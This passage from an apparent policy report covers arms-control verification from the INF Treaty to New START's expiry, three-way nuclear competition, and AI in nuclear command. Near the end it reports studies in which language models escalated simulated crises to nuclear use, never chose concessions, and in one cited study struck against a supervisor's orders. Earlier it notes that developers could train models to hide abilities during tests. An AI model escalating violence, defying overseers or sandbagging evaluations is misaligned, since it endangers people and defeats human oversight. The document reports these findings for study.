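Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, falling to 10 in the final years. A team gave 16 hours' notice of its arrival but named the site only after landing. The hosts then had one hour to stop missiles leaving the site and nine hours to bring the inspectors there. The hosts also operated the cameras. The inspectors reported only facts, and their governments decided whether the other side had complied. By the end of May 1991, American teams had carried out more than 400 inspections of all kinds and Soviet teams 230.

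The missile plant at Votkinsk, in the Ural region, needed a different kind of check because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and would go on assembling the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railway wagons. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* lists the second stage as 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its gates day and night. They could measure and X-ray large shipments and look inside eight missile canisters a year, but they could not enter the plant. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a rocket motor factory in Magna, Utah.

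The X-ray machine caused the most serious dispute. In March 1989 the Soviet side refused to let it scan three wagons, because the two governments had not yet agreed that it was ready for use. The American Secretary of State complained to the Soviet foreign minister, experts travelled to Votkinsk, and they settled the matter after five days of meetings.

Some critics thought that inspection did more for the treaty's public image than for security. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a 1988 article in the Los Angeles Times, called it "oversold" and argued that Reagan needed it for political reasons because he had attacked earlier treaties as unverifiable. The critics were partly right, because inspectors visited only declared sites. They had not found the SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union supplied to East Germany before the treaty and left off its list, which East Germany disclosed in 1990. But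 inspections made it much riskier to cheat at known bases and factories, and cheating elsewhere would have required building new ones in secret.

### Telling missiles apart by their neutrons

Inspectors at the factory gate could not check what was inside canisters already in the field. The Soviet Union was converting some SS-20 bases for the SS-25, and American negotiators feared that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. The Soviets did not want to open every canister, but the two missiles carried different numbers of warheads, one on the SS-25 and three on the SS-20.

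Plutonium in a warhead constantly gives off neutrons because some of its atoms split spontaneously. Fast neutrons pass through the wall of a canister, so a detector outside can pick them up. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains how the two sides turned this into a test. In the summer of 1989, American inspectors measured both types of missile in their canisters while Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. These readings became the benchmarks for later inspections. A missile passed if its reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark. If not, the hosts had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings.

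Suppose an SS-25 gives 100 counts in the agreed time. A canister passes if it gives 50 to 150, while an SS-20 with three similar warheads would give about 300. Because neutrons arrive at random, a reading of 100 would normally vary by only about 10 either way. Chance would therefore hardly ever cause a false alarm or make three warheads look like one.

A cheater could still have shielded the warheads or loaded an SS-20 with only one warhead, so the random opening mattered. If one of nine canisters at a base held an SS-20, opening one at random would have an 11 per cent chance of exposing it. Over ten such visits, the chance of exposing it at least once would be about 69 per cent.

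The neutron test made it much easier to tell banned missiles from permitted ones. It showed roughly how many warheads a missile carried but revealed little about their design. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, this was the only INF verification measure that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons.

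### From START I to New START

START I, which Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed in July 1991, applied this experience to long-range weapons. It required each side to cut its strategic warheads from a little over 10,000 to 6,000, as counted under the treaty's rules. New START, signed in 2010, set much lower limits, which are listed in the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025).

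| | START I (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| **Warheads** | 6,000 | 1,550 |
| **Deployed missiles and bombers** | 1,600 | 700 |
| **Launchers and bombers, deployed or not** | No overall limit | 800 |
| **How missile warheads count** | A fixed number for each type of missile | The number actually on each missile |
| **How bombers count** | One each, or usually 8 to 10 with long-range cruise missiles | One each |

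A country's warhead total depended heavily on the treaty's counting rules. Suppose a country had 240 submarine missiles of a type that START I counted as carrying eight warheads each, and had removed half of the warheads. Its total would be 1,920 under START I and 960 under New START. The START I rule was easier to check, because anyone who could count launchers could work out the maximum number of warheads. The New START rule was more accurate, but checking it required someone to look inside the missiles.

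The newer rule also made breakout easier. A country could meet the limit by moving warheads from its missiles into storage, where New START did not limit them, and later put them back. The bomber rule undercounted warheads too, since a B-52 can carry 20 cruise missiles but counted as one warhead. Negotiators accepted this partly because bombers are not normally kept loaded with nuclear weapons and are too slow for a surprise attack.

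New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. If the hosts had lied about one missile in ten, a single inspection would have a 10 per cent chance of exposing a lie, and ten inspections a 65 per cent chance. Inspectors also had neutron detectors, which this time they used to confirm that objects were not nuclear, according to *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018).

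Under New START, every missile and bomber had its own code, called a unique identifier. Inspectors could read the codes during visits, and each side had to notify the other when a weapon moved or changed status. This helped with the main weakness of a ceiling, because the treaty in effect banned any missile without a listed code, even if the country was under its limit. START I had required such codes only for mobile missiles.

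New START did not include permanent monitoring at the Votkinsk missile plant, which Russia refused to restore. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that Russia instead had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that American satellites could watch for it. The organisation judged that the verification system as a whole would detect any militarily significant violation.

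The two countries carried out 328 inspections under New START before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020, and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Under START I, American inspectors had made more than 600 visits and their counterparts more than 400. Without this information, the State Department was still highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but it could not tell whether Russia had exceeded the warhead limit by a small number.

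### How much the treaties contributed to the cuts

The world's stockpile has shrunk by more than four fifths from about 70,000 warheads in 1986. The treaties account directly for only part of this fall. The INF missiles could have carried about 4,000 warheads, counting three for each SS-20 and one for every other missile, which is less than 6 per cent of the 1986 total. The treaty did not require anyone to dismantle those warheads.

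The timing also suggests that the end of the Cold War mattered more. The American stockpile fell from about 22,000 warheads in 1989 to about 11,000 in 1994, before START I came into force that December. The United States made some of these cuts in anticipation of START I, but many followed from promises Bush and Gorbachev made in autumn 1991 to withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons. These promises were not part of any treaty, and nobody inspected the results. Bush acted soon after a failed coup in Moscow, when Americans worried about who would control the Soviet arsenal.

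Russia's economic troubles then caused some of the cuts, because old Soviet missiles were wearing out faster than Russia could afford to replace them. When New START took effect in 2011, Russia had 1,537 deployed warheads as counted under the treaty's rules. That was already below the limit of 1,550, which it had seven years to meet, so the treaty did not require it to remove any.

Better relations helped produce the treaties, but the treaties also had effects of their own. The INF Treaty came two years before the Berlin Wall fell. According to the National Security Archive, Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet attitude to inspection became a symbol of growing trust and made further agreements possible. START I also provided the framework in which Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the strategic weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

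Both sides withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without inspection, so American estimates of how many Russia still has range from 1,000 to 2,000. The end of the Cold War probably explains most of the fall in numbers, but the treaties made the cuts in long-range weapons easier to see and, while they lasted, harder to reverse.

### The INF Treaty as a model for AI

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, uses the INF Treaty to argue that distinguishability makes "security trades" possible, in which each state gives something up because it can tell whether the other has done the same. In Hickey's account, the treaty depended on two conditions: both governments considered intermediate-range missiles destabilising, and each was confident that it could recognise the other's. For AI, the second condition implies that researchers should work out how to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones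 before governments negotiate limits, though Hickey thinks the United States and China would first need to agree on which risks they share.

Hickey, who works at OpenAI, compares the parts of an AI system by how easily an outsider could tell military from civilian use. This is hardest for algorithms, somewhat easier for chips, and easiest for military hardware. Hickey therefore considers limits on the weapons that AI may control more practical than limits on the models themselves. Another proposal is a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", modelled on an agreement that let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. States would test each other's models to learn what they can do without learning how their developers built them. Like the neutron detector, such tests would answer one question without revealing other secrets.

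The INF Treaty supports only part of the argument about timing, because the basic science had to come before the treaty but the working method could follow it. The text signed in December 1987 gave inspectors the right to use radiation detectors, but they did not take the benchmark readings until 1989, and the two sides agreed on detailed procedures only in December of that year. This work could wait because physicists already understood how neutrons from a warhead behave. AI researchers do not yet have a comparable science, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, so governments that signed an AI treaty before working out how to verify it would be taking a larger risk.

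The comparison is weakest where it assumes that the inspected object stays the same. An SS-25 that passed inspection could not turn into an SS-20 overnight, whereas a developer can retrain a model after a test or show inspectors a weaker version. Hickey concedes that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon was running, because software is easy to change. A warhead's owner also cannot stop it from emitting neutrons, but a developer could train a model to hide an ability during a test.

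The INF Treaty also required a much smaller sacrifice than a limit on frontier AI would, because both sides kept similar weapons on ships and aircraft, as well as their long-range missiles. A ban on a particular kind of autonomous weapon would be closer to the INF Treaty, provided that inspectors could identify the weapon by its hardware. If only the software differed, inspectors would again have to distinguish between weapons that look the same, but without a tool like the neutron detector they used on missile canisters.

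## The end of New START and the problem of three nuclear powers

At the end of 2026, no treaty limits how many nuclear weapons the United States, Russia or China may have. Other agreements survive. The 1963 test ban still forbids nuclear explosions above ground, a 1967 treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and the NPT commits its members not to spread them. Washington and Moscow still have a crisis hotline, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep announcing ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

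### From the INF Treaty to the last day of New START

The INF Treaty ended first. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied this, saying the missile could not fly 500 km. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained in 2018 how Russia had disguised the tests. Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles not meant for use on land. It then flew the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so inspectors could not help settle the dispute. The United States withdrew in August 2019. A second reason for leaving was that China had never signed the treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range.

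New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, arguing that American sanctions made it too difficult to comply, according to JURIST's *Russia not resuming New START inspections despite renewed US treaty violation claims* (2023). In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said that Ukrainian drones had attacked Russian bomber bases with NATO's help, and that it made no sense to let Americans inspect such places. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe had become much more severe, because the United States was now arming Russia's opponent in a war.

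The following month, Russia stopped sending the United States data about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*), but it still promised to respect the numerical limits. Its last declaration, from September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Weapons*).

The two governments had already used the only extension New START allowed, so it had to end on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep its central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called the offer a "good idea", but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, Trump wrote that American experts should work on a better one instead.

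### What became of the six-month understanding

That same day, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner had negotiated an informal arrangement with Russian officials in Abu Dhabi. Both countries would observe the limits for at least six months while they discussed a new treaty. Two of its sources warned that both presidents still had to approve the arrangement.

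There is no sign that Russia and the United States agreed to an informal extension. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, confirmed that both sides wanted talks soon, but said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere" (Naharnet's *Russia, US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start soon*). On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, denied that any agreement existed, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. A few days earlier, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov had told the Russian parliament that Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did. The United States had made no matching promise.

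The talks did not begin either. On 5 August, when the six months would have run out, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) cited a source saying that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject. In late September, Peskov complained that negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026).

DeCamp adds that neither country has visibly deployed extra warheads or launchers. This is fairly good evidence about launchers, but not about warheads, which satellites cannot count. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, expect that American submarines could return to sea with more warheads on their missiles without Russia finding out. The US Navy had also disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each submarine to meet the limits, apparently reversibly. Lewis and Stein point out that Putin's offer covered the treaty's numerical limits but not its definitions or inspections,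 which would leave each government to decide which weapons counted.

### The three arsenals at the start of 2026

Governments publish little about their warheads, and the end of New START has removed one of the few official sources. The best public estimates come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, updated for 2026).

| | Deployed | In reserve | Usable stockpile | Retired, not yet dismantled |
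|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | None listed |

The deployed figures are higher than New START's limit mainly because they include all the weapons stored at bomber bases, which the treaty undercounted.

Both countries could deploy more warheads from their reserves without making new ones. Only about 810 of Russia's reserve warheads are for long-range weapons, so it could deploy roughly 2,600 long-range warheads in total. The United States could in theory deploy up to about 3,700 warheads of all kinds, if its missiles and aircraft had room for them. But Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told senators in February that Russia could quickly pull ahead in such a race. If she is right, the United States might be behind for the first years despite its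 larger reserve.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that China's stockpile grew from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025. SIPRI's estimates had risen by 90 in 2023 and 100 in 2024, but one year's smaller increase is weak evidence of a slowdown. In 2022 the Pentagon predicted that China would have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. To reach that number by the start of 2030, China would have to add 95 a year.

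China's missile force has grown faster than its warhead stockpile. Kristensen and Korda estimate China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Most Chinese warheads remain stored away from the missiles. China would therefore count as an equal under a treaty that limited launchers, as SALT I did, but as a much smaller power under one that limited warheads.

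### Missile defence and nuclear testing

American missile defence plans give Russia and China a reason to want more warheads. In January 2025 Trump ordered a defence of the whole country against missiles from any opponent, including those two. Earlier administrations had aimed mainly to stop small attacks from countries such as North Korea. The new system, called Golden Dome, is meant to include interceptors in orbit, which the ABM Treaty would have forbidden.

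In May 2025 Trump put the cost at 175 billion dollars and promised to finish in about three years. The Congressional Budget Office had just estimated that orbiting interceptors able to stop only one or two North Korean missiles might cost between 161 and 542 billion dollars over twenty years. They are expensive because the United States would need a great many of them. The interceptors keep moving as they orbit, so at any moment only a few would be close enough to the launch site to hit a rising missile.

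Even a small American missile defence matters more to China than to Russia. Suppose a surprise attack destroyed 90 per cent of each country's usable warheads, leaving China with 62 and Russia with 440. If each of the 44 long-range interceptors the United States had in 2017 stopped one warhead, 18 Chinese and 396 Russian warheads would get through. Real interceptors would do worse, but a cautious Chinese planner would not rely on their failing, and would have to allow for a much larger American system later.

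Restraint on nuclear testing has weakened too. Russia withdrew its ratification of the comprehensive test ban in 2023. In October 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary soon said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In a separate kind of test, the United States launched an unarmed Minuteman III missile from California two days before the Shenzhen summit. *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit* (Cook, 2026) quotes the Air Force as saying that it had scheduled the flight years earlier.

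### Why three ceilings may not fit together

Two rivals can agree on equal ceilings, as the United States and Russia did, but three may be unable to if each fears the other two combined.

Suppose each of the three countries demands at least as many warheads as its two rivals combined. If all three have a ceiling of 1,000, each faces 2,000. Raising the American ceiling to 2,000 satisfies the United States, but Russia and China then each face 3,000. The only ceilings that satisfy all three countries are zero. If the ceilings are a, b and c, the first country requires a ≥ b + c and the second requires b ≥ a + c. Adding these gives a + b ≥ a + b + 2c, which can be true only if c is zero. The same reasoning shows that a and b must also be zero.

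Without a treaty, the same demand would drive an arms race. In the example below, the United States and Russia start at the New START limit, and China starts at its current stockpile. The three then take turns matching their rivals' combined total.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,550 | 1,550 | 620 |
| The United States responds | **2,170** | 1,550 | 620 |
| Russia responds | 2,170 | **2,790** | 620 |
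| China responds | 2,170 | 2,790 | **4,960** |
| The United States responds again | **7,750** | 2,790 | 4,960 |

The result depends entirely on the demand to match both rivals combined, and governments do not have to plan that way. If each country wanted only to equal its strongest rival, equal ceilings would satisfy all three. A country that wanted only enough surviving warheads to retaliate would need to consider how many of its warheads its rivals could destroy or intercept, but it would not need to match their totals. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States did not need to outnumber Russia and China combined to deter them.

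American planners who want a larger force usually want it because they target the other side's weapons, so each new silo in China adds a target. Independent researchers have counted about 320 silos in China's three new fields. At two warheads per silo, the United States would need about 640 warheads to cover them, or 41 per cent of the warheads New START allowed it to deploy. It would then have trouble covering Russia's forces as well without exceeding the old limit. A government content to threaten retaliation against other kinds of target would not have this problem, so part of the disagreement over three-way arms control is about nuclear targeting.

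The Washington naval treaty of 1922 is a precedent for unequal ceilings among several powers. It limited the battleship fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan accepted this partly because the other two had to spread their ships over several oceans. But Japanese nationalists resented the lower figure, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

### What the three governments want

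Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, says that arms control without China is now impossible because of its "vast and rapidly growing stockpile". In Washington's view, a new treaty with Russia alone would limit American forces while leaving China, which those forces are also meant to deter, free to expand its arsenal. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary responsible for arms control, also wants a treaty to cover all Russian warheads. New START left out short-range weapons, of which Russia has about 1,800 and the United States about 200.

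Trump has been less consistent. In January 2026 he told the *New York Times* that China should take part, but added, "I would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". The next month Yeaw said the administration wanted agreements involving all three countries.

China answers that its stockpile is about a sixth of the American one, and that the two largest nuclear powers have a "special and primary" duty to cut first. Shen Jian, its disarmament ambassador, said, "China will not take part in nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage." This position is understandable, because if each country cut its stockpile by half, the United States would keep 1,850 warheads and China 310, perhaps too few for enough of them to survive a first strike. If all three countries had to go down to 620, China would give up nothing. An equal ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would not constrain China for many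 years, so the United States would gain little from it.

China also has more to lose from inspection. A country with a small arsenal relies on its rivals not knowing exactly where all its weapons are, and a full exchange of data would help an attacker trying to destroy them all. But China's argument is weaker for launchers, since it has caught up there. China also has not indicated how far the others would have to cut before it joined.

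Russia has not pressed China to take part. It responds to the American demand for China's inclusion by asking that Britain and France, which have 225 and 290 warheads, be included too. Together with the United States, these allies have 4,215 warheads, close to Russia's 4,400. Russia and China together have 5,020. A treaty between the two groups would avoid the need to balance three separate arsenals, but Russia and China are not allies in the way that NATO members are, and neither has proposed sharing a ceiling. Russia may also find the demand for Britain and France useful as a reply to Washington, since Arms Control Association's *The Deal That Trump Can Secure With Russia* notes that it made the same demand the last time the United States insisted on including China.

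### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. The leaders repeated that nobody could win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one. They also said their countries would "conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

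The declaration does not set a date for this dialogue or say who will conduct it. It contains no commitments to limits, cuts, inspections or data exchanges, and does not mention New START, missile defence or nuclear testing. Putin acknowledged that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told reporters that there were no grounds to expect formal talks, whether with the United States alone or with China as well. But he said contacts between the three leaders might bring a detailed discussion closer (Kommersant).

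Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, called the result "useful but woefully insufficient" in Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The three countries made the same statement about nuclear war with Britain and France in 2022, when they also named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal. The five have held a regular dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without agreeing on any limits. Kimball is right that the new text goes no further than these earlier efforts, except that it may be an advance that Xi has personally committed China to a nuclear dialogue with the other two, after talks between American and Chinese officials in 2023 led to nothing lasting.

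Kimball proposes that all five countries freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START. Satellites could check the launchers, but checking the warheads would require inspectors. China would also have to stop at 620 warheads while the United States and Russia kept thousands, the kind of inequality it has refused to make permanent. A freeze on launchers alone would be easier for China to accept, now that it has so many, but would leave all three free to put more warheads on each missile.

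### Why proven verification did not save the treaties

The United States and Russia had counted each other's warheads for years under New START, and their methods had not failed when the treaty ended. But inspectors can enter a country only with its government's consent, and Russia withdrew that consent during a war. The United States was also confident that a Russian missile violated the INF Treaty, but five years of accusations did not persuade Russia to give it up.

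Better monitoring cannot make a government want an agreement that has lost its value. In the numerical model of an arms agreement, permanent restraint is worth 30, and cheating that the other side detects after one period is worth 14. Suppose a third country starts arming and the agreement stops its members from responding, so the value of mutual restraint falls from 3 to 1.2 per period. Permanent restraint is then worth only 12, and a government does better by cheating even if it is caught after one period. If the value per period falls below 1, the payoff when both sides race, a government does better by leaving openly, and verification does not affect that decision. American officials make roughly this argument about China.

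New START's fixed term made it more fragile, because it would expire unless both governments acted to replace it. If it had had no end date, one of them would have had to withdraw to end it, and take the blame. That is a modest protection at best, since the United States withdrew from both the ABM and INF treaties, which had no end date.

Some restraint may have outlasted the treaty. Ten months after it expired, the United States and Russia apparently each still had a reason not to be the first to expand. This is hard to judge because neither country could have built many new missiles this year, even if it had wanted to. Kristensen and Korda report that the new American land-based missile is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original budget, and that Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late. Either country could have added warheads to its existing missiles,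 however, and the other might not know.

A limit on AI between the United States and China would face the same outside pressure, probably much sooner. China still has only a sixth as many warheads as the United States after years of rapid growth. If a third country started with an eighth of the compute that an AI treaty allowed and doubled it every year, it would reach the limit in three years. The United States and China would then have to bring that country into the treaty, raise their own limit or let it overtake them, even if each could prove that the other had never cheated.

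## Human control of nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

Most of the limits on military AI that governments have discussed are promises that a human will make certain decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon or whether a drone may open fire. Rivals find these promises easier to make than any cap on the number of weapons, because nobody has to dismantle anything or admit an inspector. But the promises are very hard to verify, because software can replace the human without changing anything an outsider can see.

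### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command is the chain of sensors, people and radio links through which a country notices an attack, decides what to do and sends the order. AI could help with warning, advice and communications, and in principle it could also send the launch order. The Soviet Union came closest to automating the launch order in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system that could send the order to retaliate after the country's leaders had died, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to act.

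Fujimoto and Benz describe American plans to speed up the earlier stages. A 2022 Pentagon strategy would link the sensors and commanders of all the armed services in one network, with AI sorting the incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the strategy's five priorities is to bring nuclear command into the network.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm, reasoning that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was also new, and ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of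 rocket engines.

Historians disagree about how close the false alarm came to causing war, because Petrov could not launch anything himself and his superiors would have wanted other evidence. But his judgement drew on how an American president would plausibly start a nuclear war, which the computer had no data about.

A modern system might well recognise the reflections, but better warning could weaken the human check. Suppose the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year, and the warning system raises a false alarm once in ten years. An alarm then has about a 1 per cent chance of being real, and officers who have seen false alarms will doubt the next one. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, an alarm still has only about a 9 per cent chance of being real. But an officer might serve a whole career without seeing a false alarm, and so would have little reason to distrust the system.

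AI could also change how long leaders have to decide. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. Detecting it, confirming the attack and sending out an order use up much of that, so a president might have ten minutes or less. Faster analysis could leave more time to decide, but armed forces that plan around faster machines may come to expect faster decisions. In a December 2025 resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, the UN General Assembly expressed concern that AI could shorten the time available and make an accidental launch more likely.

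AI that only searches for weapons may be as dangerous as AI that helps to control them, because strategic stability depends on each side having forces that its rival cannot find. Suppose a country keeps four missile submarines at sea. If its rival has an independent 50 per cent chance of locating each one, it has a 6 per cent chance of locating all four. If software that combines sonar, satellite and other data raises the chance for each submarine to 90 per cent, the chance of locating all four rises to 66 per cent. The rival would still have to sink them at almost the same moment, and submarines may never become that easy to find. But fear of this alone might lead a government to keep its missiles on higher alert or let commanders launch sooner. A promise to keep humans in control of weapons would not prevent this, since humans would make all of these decisions.

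### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Recent experiments give some idea of the advice leaders might get from AI. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. The scenarios put the leaders under different pressures, such as a wavering alliance or the fear of a first strike, and 12 of the games had a deadline.

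On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, publicly announced an intention and secretly chose an action. Both sides moved simultaneously. The 30 options ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only verbal descriptions of them, so they had to work out which were more severe. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Governments could use an incident channel to share that kind of information.

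In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times a simulated accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Eight of the options involved some kind of concession, but no model chose any of them in 329 turns, even when it was losing.

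The results for GPT-5.2 show that safety tests of such systems can mislead if they leave out deadlines. Without a deadline, it lost every game against another model and used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of its games, so a tester who ran only those games would have judged it very restrained. With a deadline, it used the weapons in every game and won 75 per cent.

The experiment probably exaggerates how readily the models would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. Every game ended with a winner, and in some scenarios the model was told that its opportunity might not come again, which encouraged escalation. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. No humans played the same games for comparison, and newer models have replaced all three.

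Other studies have had similar results. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models escalated early, with rare and unpredictable jumps to violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues, models carried out nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a US-China crisis scenario to language models and to human national security experts, and found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts.

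Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A more realistic danger is that a president keeps full control of the decision but relies on an AI briefing that presents nuclear use as an ordinary option and includes no option to make concessions.

### What the promises of human control cover

Governments' promises differ in whether they would cover such a briefing. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The same year, it joined Britain and France in a similar statement to the other members of the NPT. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment, affirming the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

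In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on military AI in Shenzhen, during the visit that also produced the declaration on nuclear dialogue. His account of the agreement varied. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. In the same sentence he said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later spoke only of launching a "major military operation".

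| Promise or demand | What humans should control | What the wording leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | All actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision | Which actions are critical, and what a human "in the loop" must do |
| Britain and France, 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Which actions are critical, and how much "involvement" is enough |
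| United States and China, 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Whether AI may supply the warning, the options and the advice |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Nuclear "command, control and communications systems" | What "oversight" of a whole system requires |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, according to Bessent | "Any military decisions", or only "major" ones | What counts as major, and what makes a human "involved" |

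The most important difference between the promises is the word "informing". The American, British and French promises of 2022 include it, so they arguably cover warning systems and AI briefings, which both inform a president's decision. The promise by Biden and Xi omits it and covers neither. A president who approved a launch within five minutes because a machine had reported incoming missiles would still comply with its text. China may have wanted the narrower wording. Two months earlier, it had declined to endorse a summit document from Seoul that used the word "informing", although that document also dealt with many other subjects.

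The Shenzhen agreement is broader in that it also covers conventional weapons. But its term "involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who switches on a system in the morning is involved in everything it attacks that day. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

Most of the nuclear powers voted against a wider rule in the UN General Assembly in December 2025. The resolution demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command systems, and urged nuclear states to publish policies confirming that these systems would not on their own initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The United States, Russia,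 Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, found it unsurprising that no nuclear-weapon state supported the resolution.

Britain and France therefore voted against a text that quoted their own promise. They probably object less to human control than to other countries making rules for their nuclear forces. A rule for whole command systems would also cover satellites and communications, where armed forces have the most use for AI. Countries without nuclear weapons have kept pressing for human control, but they have little leverage. According to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026), 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of these weapons on 4 December, at a conference the nuclear powers did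 not attend.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The UN defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, as quoted in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Some have existed for decades, such as warships' defensive guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically because no sailor could react in time. Few governments want to ban these guns. The harder cases are weapons that select people as targets or search for targets over a wide area.

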